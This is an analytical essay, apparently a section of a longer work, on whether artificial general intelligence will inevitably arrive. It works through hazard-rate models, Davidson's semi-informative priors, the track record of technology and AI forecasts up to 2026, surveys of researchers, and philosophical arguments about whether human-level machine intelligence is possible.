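Nobody has a single reliable scale of intelligence on which to add up gains. An alternative is to treat the arrival of AGI as a chance event with a hazard rate, which is the chance that it happens in a given year, provided it has not happened already. If hₜ is the hazard rate in year t, the chance of getting through n years without AGI is

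P(T > n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If AGI has a 1 percent chance of being built in each year that it hasn't yet been built, the chance of no AGI after 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. After 500 years it is under 1 percent, and it keeps falling toward zero. This reasoning is probably what most people have in mind when they say AGI is bound to come eventually.

The result changes if the hazard rate falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1/(t + 1)² in year t, which makes it 25 percent in the first year, 11 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. It never reaches zero, so AGI could still arrive in any year, however late. Yet the chance of no AGI after n years is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which falls toward one half but never below it, so there is a 50 percent chance that AGI never arrives. Nearly all the chance of success is in the early years. If AGI hasn't arrived after ten years,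 the chance that it ever will is only about 8 percent.

AGI is certain to arrive eventually if the yearly hazard rates sum to infinity, but not if the sum is finite, unless the rate in some year is 100 percent. The chance of no AGI after n years is the product of 1 − h for each year, where h is that year's hazard rate. Since 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, this product is at most e raised to the power −(h₁ + … + hₙ), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the later hazard rates are so small that the product approaches a number above zero. Hazard rates of 1/(t + 1) give the harmonic series again, so their sum is infinite, while rates of 1/(t + 1)² have a finite sum. A small finite sum is enough to make AGI very likely, because hazard rates that sum to 3 already bring the chance that it never arrives below 5 percent.

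AI research might also end permanently. Suppose each year there is a 1 percent chance of AGI and a 0.2 percent chance of a permanent stop, such as human extinction. Years in which neither happens don't affect which comes first, so only the ratio of the two chances matters, and the probability that AGI ever arrives is 0.01/0.012, or about 83 percent. If there is also a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, the probability falls to 75 percent.

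These figures are only examples, but they show that Harris was wrong to call the rate of progress irrelevant. If the yearly chance of AGI were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and the yearly chance of a permanent stop were still 0.2 percent, AGI would come first only one time in three, because slower progress leaves more time for a disaster. A temporary halt would lower the odds less. If all AI research stopped for fifty years and then resumed at the old rate, the chance of a permanent stop during the gap would be about 10 percent. If no permanent stop occurred, the odds of AGI would be the same as before the halt.

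### Estimating the hazard from past failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate the hazard rate from the long record of failure to build AGI. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person hears only how much effort researchers have put in and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost.

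Each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial. The simplest way to estimate the chance of success from such trials is the rule of succession, which Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures up to 2020, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036. Davidson rejects this result because the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent within ten years. Starting with such high estimates makes the later ones too high as well, even after 64 failures.

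Davidson's remedy is to set the chance of success in the first year by looking at comparable achievements:

- Eleven ambitious goals that scientific and technical fields reached took a median of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that these are all successes, Davidson took 1/300 as a conservative estimate.
- Technologies that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1/130.
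- Researchers were pursuing about ten other transformative technologies in 2020, and a chance above 1/100 for each would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.
- Mathematicians had solved notable conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year.

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and settles on 1/300, with a preferred range from 1/1000 to 1/100. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is

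1/(γ + n/α),

where 1/γ is the chance in the first year and α controls how quickly failure lowers it. With γ = 300 and α = 1, the 64 failures bring the yearly chance down from 1/300 to 1/364, which gives about 4 percent by 2036. Davidson also tried counting trials by growth in the number of researchers or in computing power. The combined estimate, with a 10 percent initial weight on AGI being impossible, was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

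Davidson assumes that the true yearly chance of AGI being developed is constant but unknown. Each year without AGI makes the lower values more plausible, so the estimate falls, but slowly. Anyone who expected in 1956 that AGI would take centuries should hardly be surprised by 64 years without it, so those years are only weak evidence that it will never come.

For a fixed γ and α, these yearly chances sum to infinity, as the harmonic series does, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually if the trials continue. This certainty comes from the starting assumptions, because Davidson spreads belief over possible yearly chances above zero and has to add the possibility of exactly zero separately. With that possibility included, every year without AGI makes impossibility a little more likely. For example, an initial weight of 20 percent on impossibility grows to 23 percent by 2020 if the first-year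 chance is 1/300.

"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. With a first-year chance of 1/300, there is a 33 percent chance that AGI takes more than 600 years and a 6 percent chance that it takes more than 5,000. In another version, each 1 percent increase in the total AI research ever done counts as a trial, and the number of researchers stops growing in 2100. The chance of having no AGI after 1.2 million years is then between 28 and 41 percent, depending on how fast the workforce grows before 2100. With a fixed workforce, each further 1 percent takes longer than the last, so trials continue forever but become rarer. A small risk of a permanent stop matters much more when the hazard rate falls like this. Adding the earlier example's 0.2 percent yearly risk of a stop to the version that starts at 1/300 cuts the chance that AGI ever arrives from 100 percent to about 50 percent.

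Treating each year as a trial is a simplification. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the method, objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson accepts that the model is unrealistic but argues that the choice of inputs matters more than the use of trials. In a model where researchers had to complete ten steps in order, the yearly chance of AGI began much lower than in the simple model but came within about a factor of two of it after fifty years. The results are this close because the ten-step model doesn't specify how many steps remain, and there might be only one.

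The estimates drop sharply if several abilities are known to be missing. Using Laplace's rule, Davidson puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 20 percent if one ability is missing, 4 percent if two independent ones are, and 0.8 percent if three are. By 2120 the chances are 61, 37 and 22 percent, so missing abilities mostly delay AGI rather than rule it out.

The method's main limit now is that it deliberately leaves out evidence, including everything AI systems can do. Davidson says the method isn't useful when that evidence is reliable and informative, just as nobody should estimate the next iPhone's release date from the gaps between past releases once Apple has announced it. In 2021 the omission made the near-term estimates too high, because AI systems were clearly still far from AGI. Assuming no AGI by 2025 cut the estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 percent.

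In 2026 the omission makes the estimates too low. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a forecasting model whose original version used measurements by the research organization METR of how long a programming task AI can complete. That version predicted when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding. Davidson's isolated observer would not know of these measurements and would count 2025 as one more failed year, just like 1965, so Davidson's figures are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. METR's measurements are a much better guide to the next few years, but they provide little evidence about the hazard rate in later centuries if current methods stall, and whether AGI eventually arrives also depends on that rate.

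## How well have technology trends and AI forecasts predicted the future?

Some extrapolations of technology trends are old enough to check against what happened. Their record bears on premise 3 of the argument from progress, that improvement will continue for as long as AGI takes unless something stops it. It also helps in judging how far to trust a predicted date for AGI.

### One S-curve or many

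Kurzweil agrees with his critics that no single technology improves exponentially forever. As Fisher and Severini explain his view, each technology follows an S-curve, but as one flattens, another takes over and climbs more steeply. Computing went from electrical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil calls the result a "cascade of S-curves" and holds that its overall shape is exponential.

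That last step needs a further assumption. If each new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and takes as long as the one before, the cascade grows exponentially. If each raises the ceiling by the same fixed amount, it grows linearly, and if each adds half as much as the last, it levels off. Kurzweil predicts exponential growth because he thinks new technologies have improved on old ones by large multiples and expects this to continue.

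Modis, who expects all growth under competition to level off, thinks Kurzweil has plotted the middle of one very large S-curve. It is hard to tell from the data whether he is right, because an S-curve becomes obviously different from an exponential only after much of the growth is over. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so a quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling still grows 99 percent as fast as a true exponential.

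Modis has had trouble locating ceilings himself, although he reckons he has probably fitted more S-curves to data than anyone in history. In 2005 he fitted one to several years of figures on internet adoption and expected use to settle at around 72 percent. By the time Fisher and Severini checked, about 92 percent of Americans were online, some 20 points above his ceiling, and the number was still rising. Modis had offered his figure as a rough indication and not as science. Still, this should have been an easy case, because a share of the population can't exceed 100 percent, while nobody knows whether technology as a whole has a ceiling. Smartphones are probably part of the reason he was wrong, since they brought people online who would never have bought a computer. If so, a new S-curve started on top of the old one, much as Kurzweil would have expected.

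### The rising price of progress

Even if a technology trend continues, sustaining it may take more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measured research productivity, or how much growth each researcher produces. It divided the growth rate of some result, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a crop, by the number of researchers working on it, estimated from research spending. Research productivity fell in nearly every field examined. Keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the economy, research productivity halves about every 13 years. Fisher and Severini cite this figure as a problem for people who expect progress to accelerate.

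Chips kept improving at a roughly constant rate throughout those decades. Chip companies sustained Moore's law by hiring more researchers; the trend did not continue by itself. If research productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5 percent a year, to keep the rate of improvement steady.

Progress could continue even if research effort stopped growing, but it would be slower. Suppose each doubling of a technology's performance takes twice as much research as the one before. A fixed staff that needs one year for the first doubling will need two years for the second and four for the third. Performance then grows linearly instead of exponentially, so the staff can eventually reach any level, but ten doublings will take 1,023 years. Falling research productivity is therefore a serious objection to Kurzweil's dates and a weaker one to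 the claim that progress will reach AGI at some point. It also makes premise 3 depend on people continuing to fund research. Exponential progress requires a growing supply of researchers, which can't outgrow the population forever unless machines do some of the work.

### How far ahead a trend is reliable

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested extrapolation on the historical costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from earlier points in each record, using only the data before each point, and compared them with the actual costs. Their model assumes that the logarithm of the cost falls by some average amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. Errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, by about as much as the model implies, so a forecaster can estimate beforehand how wrong a forecast is likely to be.

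In the simplest version, the shocks are independent and have standard deviation σ. Someone who has m years of data and looks τ years ahead should expect a typical error in the logarithm of the cost of

σ√(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term arises because a short historical record gives only a rough estimate of the average rate, and the error in that estimate recurs in every future year.

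If a technology's cost has fallen by about 10 percent a year for 20 years, with yearly shocks of about 10 percent, the forecast for ten years ahead is a little over a third of today's cost, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. The forecast for forty years ahead is a 55-fold fall, with a typical error of a factor of 3. The cost is almost certain to fall, but the date it reaches the forty-year forecast is uncertain by about eleven years either way.

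This gives some support to the view that AGI will come eventually, but there are reasons for caution. The formula assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same, which Modis disputes. Farmer and Lafond also excluded technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, because they wanted to study progress. Finally, cost can be measured in dollars, but there is no agreed unit for general intelligence.

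Sudden leaps ahead of a trend seem to be uncommon. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures a leap by how many years of earlier progress it equals. A jump in computer chess in 2007 equaled a little over five years. Leaps equal to more than about ten years appear to be rare, and the group had verified only around five, though it had not finished looking. It left out cases where a quantity rises from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new model when the first one is made.

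### How airliners stopped getting faster

A trend can also stop. The Douglas DC-3, an airliner introduced in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles per hour. The Boeing 707, introduced in 1958, cruised at between 550 and 600. Someone who expected speeds to nearly triple again every 22 years would have predicted about 1,650 miles per hour for 1980 and more than 13,000 for 2024. The 1980 prediction would have seemed reasonable for a while, because Concorde began carrying passengers at about 1,350 miles per hour in 1976. But the airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and the Boeing 787, introduced in 2011, cruises at about 560, no faster than the 707.

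Airliners stopped getting faster mainly because higher speeds made flights more expensive. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so a faster airliner burns much more fuel per passenger, and most passengers preferred a cheap ticket. Supersonic aircraft also produce a loud boom, which led governments to restrict flights over land. Meanwhile, engineers kept making airliners safer, quieter and more economical. By 2011, aircraft had never stopped improving, even though their speed hadn't changed in half a century.

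Something similar could happen with AI if customers paid for cheaper and more reliable systems but not for the last missing human abilities. The comparison is weak, though, because engineers in 1958 already knew about the sound barrier, and nobody has found an equivalent barrier at the human level of intelligence. In mathematics, machines have gone well past most people without hitting such a barrier.

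### Simon's ten years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that some machines could already think, learn and create. He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics found beautiful. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or at least statements about them.

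*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reviewed the results eight years into the ten-year forecast. The chess program that Simon had written with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In geometry, a reviewer had praised a machine's "new" proof about isosceles triangles as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around 300 AD. Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, had claimed in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they proved none in that time. Dreyfus saw a pattern across the field of dramatic early success followed by sudden difficulty.

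In 1966, a scientific committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Five US agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years, and after the report they cut most of the funding. Britain withdrew much of its support for AI after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973. Funding collapsed again in the late 1980s, when companies found that expert systems cost too much to maintain.

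A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted it would happen within ten. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s. Dreyfus was right about the first few years after he wrote, but his longer-term prediction wasn't much better than Simon's. He thought that major progress on the harder kinds of thinking would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only prototype. Today's LLMs have made that progress on digital computers, though a defender of Dreyfus could point out that their networks are loosely modeled on the brain.

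### Forecasts since 2025

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

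| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
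| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected more from AI than most on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving the open problem by the end of 2027. The heads of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts, though they were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have predicted well.

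Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older average, so he put many of his forecasts between the two. The faster trend continued. He had also treated a rise in scores from 2 to 4 percent more like a rise from 10 to 12, but when scores are growing exponentially, it is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20.

If most forecasters wrongly expected a slowdown, their misses on mathematics, programming and revenue largely repeat one mistake, which makes the record slightly weaker evidence about the future than if the mistakes were independent. The underestimates were also mainly of test scores and sales. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds that they were right.

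A few people expected faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described an extremely fast route to superintelligence. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, a year's worth of the scenario takes about eighteen months, a much smaller error than Simon's. They underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's count, Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

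Simon generalized from a handful of programs that could do something striking, while the recent forecasters had years of measurements of how performance was changing. That is some reason to trust current short-range forecasts more than his, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long the measured trends will last.

### What AI researchers expect

Polls of researchers go back almost as far as Simon. In a poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human. Of the answers reproduced in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the most popular was "more than 50 years", which 25 percent chose.

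Few polls have offered "never" as an answer, though it is the most relevant one to whether AGI is inevitable. One exception was in 2006, when organizers of a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of AI research asked participants when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who answered, 41 percent chose "never" and another 41 percent chose more than 50 years.

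Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 that asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Some respondents ticked "never": 1.2 percent for the 10 percent level, 4.1 percent for the 50 percent level and 16.5 percent for the 90 percent level. Those who ticked "never" for the 90 percent level may still have expected such a machine, but not with that much confidence. The rest, more than four-fifths of respondents, named a year by which they thought it at least 90 percent likely, which comes close to calling it inevitable.

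The two surveys differ too much to show that the share of doubters fell sharply in six years. The earlier one asked about "every other aspect of human intelligence", a much higher bar than the most professions of the later one. The samples also differed, and about two-thirds of the later one came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organized. Fisher and Severini add that people who answer a survey about AGI probably take the idea seriously already. Müller and Bostrom also left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median of 2075 is earlier than it would have been with those answers included. Oddly, almost 18 percent of respondents agreed that no research method would ever contribute to such a machine, over four times as many as answered "never" at the 50 percent level.

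AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016, with a higher threshold that requires unaided machines to outperform humans at every task. Respondents must assume that science continues without major disruption. In 2016 they gave an even chance of this happening by 2061, and in 2022 by 2059, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). A year later, the date had moved up to 2047 in a survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

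The same researchers gave a very different date when asked about jobs. They didn't expect an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation until 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines that outperform people at every task. A machine that could do the latter could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. The gap makes it hard to take either as a considered forecast.

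Nobody has a track record at predicting AGI, since no such forecast has yet come due. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organization RAND, list this among the field's main weaknesses. They also note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. But they found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom repeat an old complaint that AI predictions always cluster around 25 years away, no matter when they are made. The AI Impacts surveys, at least, don't fit that pattern, since the predicted wait for an even chance of AGI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

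### The newest dates

In November 2026 several forecasters moved their dates again. Legg put the chance of his Minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *‘I was seriously wrong’*, 2026).

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to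 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would be well above the threshold for AGI, let alone Legg's minimal version, so they expect considerably faster progress than he does.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They infer that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. If so, AI has begun to supply some of the extra research effort that Bloom and his coauthors found progress requires. Several simple extrapolations from this and similar figures put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a fuller model gives a median of February 2027.

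These forecasts rely heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an AI speedup as large as 1.7 by November, though the result would be much less surprising if the true figure were near 1.3. The forecasters reasonably concluded that their model was wrong and looked for the reasons, but a model that has just failed this badly isn't a firm basis for new dates, even after repairs. The direction of the error does suggest that AI research is moving faster than careful observers expected.

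### What a date can and can't show

Simon also predicted, without giving a date, that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. The failure of his ten-year predictions didn't refute this one, which now looks far more plausible than it did in 1967.

A missed date counts against the claim that AGI will come eventually, but how much depends on how confident the forecaster was in that date. Suppose two people both put a 90 percent chance on AGI arriving someday. One gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving before 2028, and the other only 5 percent. If 2028 begins without AGI, the first should lower the chance that it ever comes to 75 percent, because most of that 90 percent was for the years before 2028. The second should lower it only to about 89 percent.

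The chance that AGI ever arrives can't be less than the chance that it arrives by a particular year. Anyone who accepts Legg's 65 percent forecast therefore has to accept at least a 65 percent chance of Minimal AGI eventually. But the forecast doesn't set a minimum probability for the claim that nobody can stop AGI, because it covers only what people will probably do rather than what they could do.

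Most of these forecasts also assume that nothing will stop AI development. Müller and Bostrom, like AI Impacts, told respondents to suppose that science would continue without major negative disruption, so both surveys measured whether respondents expected AGI if nothing prevented it. To turn such an answer into an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate the chance of a disruption. If there were a 20 percent chance of a disruption that prevented AGI entirely, a 90 percent forecast would fall to 72 percent. Lifland and colleagues likewise make their 2027 date conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for the whole industry to pause.

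## Is a machine with human-level intelligence possible?

Every date in the last section presupposes that someone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. This is premise 1 of the argument from progress, and its defenders usually support it by pointing to the human brain. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts and is made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else. Brains can compose symphonies and prove theorems, so the laws of physics allow objects that do these things. The brain is therefore an existence proof, an example showing that something is possible.

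The example proves only that general intelligence is possible in a living organism. A critic can accept this and still doubt that people could ever build it. Chalmers offers two arguments to answer this doubt, one about copying the brain and one about the evolution that produced it.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers calls the first one the emulation argument. It has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
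2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters. By emulating a brain, he means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of its behavior. An emulation of a Lisbon taxi driver would have to find its way around, haggle and tell stories about as well as the driver does, but it wouldn't have to say exactly what the driver will say on a given day.

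Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys fit this description, and he sees no sign that the brain is an exception. Someone who rejects the premise that the brain is a machine will probably have to say that something nonphysical, such as a soul, intervenes in it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but this view alone doesn't refute the premise, because experience could accompany the brain's activity without changing behavior. The objection works only if a nonphysical process changes what people do and nobody can imitate or recreate it. He finds little evidence for such a process, but adds that too little is known about the brain and consciousness to call the matter entirely settled.

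For the second premise, Chalmers argues that a computer can in principle simulate microscopic physical processes to any degree of accuracy, and so can simulate any machine made up of them. This is a much better argument that emulation is possible than that it will happen "before long". A brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and storing one byte for each would take a hundred trillion terabytes. In practice, an emulation would have to work at a coarser level, such as the brain's 86 billion or so neurons and the several hundred trillion connections between them. Thinking probably doesn't depend on the exact position of every atom, since people can still think when they have a fever or have drunk coffee, but nobody yet knows which details an emulation could leave out.

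The third premise is close to true by definition if intelligence depends only on what a system can do. Anyone who thinks intelligence also requires understanding will want to dispute it, as the philosopher John Searle did.

If emulation would work in principle, a machine with human-level intelligence is possible, even if nobody ever builds one that way.

### What evolution shows

The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can too. Evolution works without goals or understanding, through small variations that persist if they help organisms reproduce. Engineers should be able to work much faster because they can aim at a target, discard a bad design in an afternoon and borrow a good one from another field.

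Chalmers says critics could resist this argument by claiming that evolution followed a history too complicated for anyone to repeat, needed processes that aren't mechanical, or had an enormous amount of luck. He therefore adds to both premises the condition that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do more plausible, but anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the premise about evolution instead.

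In 2012, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined the possibility that evolution produced intelligence on Earth by luck. Anyone who asks how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence must belong to a species in which it succeeded. If the universe is big enough, it will contain such observers whether evolution produces intelligent life on one in ten habitable planets or only one in 10²⁰. They therefore can't infer from evolution's success on their own planet whether that success was easy or extremely improbable. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a person's own existence is evidence for theories under which more observers exist, which would favor the view that it was easy. If the correct figure were one in 10²⁰, engineers who planned to copy evolution by simulating it might have to rerun the whole process 10²⁰ times.

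This objection weakens the claim that people can repeat what evolution did, but it barely affects the claim that an intelligent machine is possible. Anyone who sees a winning lottery ticket can copy its number, however unlikely that number was to win. Similarly, people have billions of working brains to study, so the emulation argument does not depend on how likely brains were to evolve.

Other animals also provide some evidence that luck wasn't the whole story. Observers will always find intelligence in their own lineage, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee clever animals on distant branches of the tree of life. Octopuses can open jars, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had hardly any brain. Crows make tools. Shulman and Bostrom count such parallels as evidence that evolution could get much of the way to human intelligence without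 extraordinary luck. The parallels aren't evidence about the last step, to language and science, which only one surviving species has taken.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that people are more than machines. The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system that is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel could construct a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system did prove G, it would prove something false. A sound system therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true.

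Lucas reasoned that any machine for proving theorems corresponds to a formal system and therefore has a sentence G that it can't prove. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Since the same argument applies to every such machine, Lucas concluded that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument and concluded that human thought depends on quantum processes that no computer can carry out.

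The usual reply is that the mathematician knows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To know that G is true outright, the mathematician would have to know that the system is consistent. That may be possible for a short list of axioms, but a program that matched a human mind would be far too complicated for anyone to check. People's beliefs aren't reliably consistent, so it is doubtful that they have the advantage Lucas claims for them.

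Chalmers's answer doesn't depend on who is right about Gödel. Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system, though one that uses unusual physics. If brains can use that physics, an artificial device presumably could too. The result would not be an ordinary computer program, but the definition of AGI doesn't require one. Penrose's theory would therefore undermine predictions that conventional computers will soon produce AGI, but it wouldn't rule out AGI.

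The limit Lucas describes is also narrow. A machine can keep a firm's accounts without proving its own Gödel sentence. It can do important mathematics too, since any proof a computer can check is a proof inside a formal system.

### Behavior without understanding

Searle objected in 1980 that running a program can't by itself produce understanding. He imagined sitting in a closed room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the shapes of the characters in the rulebook and passes back the characters it specifies. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. Yet Searle doesn't understand a word, and he argued that a computer running a program only does what he does in the room.

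In this story, the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle accepts that a machine could behave this way but denies that it must therefore understand. Chalmers can therefore set the objection aside by using "intelligence" to refer only to behavior and dispositions to behave. A machine that produced the outputs of a superb scientist would transform the world, whether or not it understood anything. Chalmers also thinks Searle is wrong, because a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would share its understanding, but the possibility of AGI doesn't depend on whether Chalmers is right about this.

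Some philosophers distrust this emphasis on behavior. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Patrick Lin wrote that the case for AGI having already arrived seemed to rest on the Turing test and behaviorism, the doctrine that having a mind is nothing more than being disposed to behave in certain ways. He considered this a "huge liability". The worry is reasonable when someone infers from a machine's behavior that it has a mind. It matters much less if AGI is defined by ability, since one can agree that a machine does a lawyer's job without taking any view on its inner life.

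Searle accepted that machines could think, and he described people's bodies and brains as machines. He rejected the idea that the right program is enough to make a machine think.

### Can mathematics model a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue for a stronger conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), that AGI is impossible in roughly the way that a perpetual motion machine is. Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their reasoning in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* They argue that the brain is a complex system and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behavior, and they hold that no such model of a complex system is possible. They conclude that AGI is impossible.

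Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex only if nobody can average its behavior over time and space without losing information, and its next step depends on much more than the last one or two. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples. They argue that even an approximate model of such a system must fail because the model's results "will deviate exponentially from reality".

Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith use "cannot" in two ways. It may mean that no known mathematics can model complex systems, or that no mathematics ever could. Their survey of existing methods and how those methods fail supports the weaker claim, but AGI is impossible only if the stronger one is true. Rapaport contrasts their argument with Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, because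 assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. To rule out a future revolution in mathematics, they appeal to the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, and Rapaport observes that people before Newton and Leibniz could have dismissed calculus in the same way.

Rapaport also denies that AGI requires a perfect model of anything. People cope with a complicated world using crude, partial models. They drive without a mathematical guarantee of safety, and they miss puns. So a machine would only have to perform within the range of human ability. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

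Weather models show why exponential error matters less than it seems to. A model that starts from today's conditions can't forecast the weather on a particular afternoon two months from now, because tiny errors grow until they swamp the forecast. But the afternoon it simulates will still have plausible clouds, winds and showers. Similarly, an emulated brain might soon diverge from the person it was copied from and still be as intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith's argument counts against predicting what an individual will do, which is much harder than building something comparably able.

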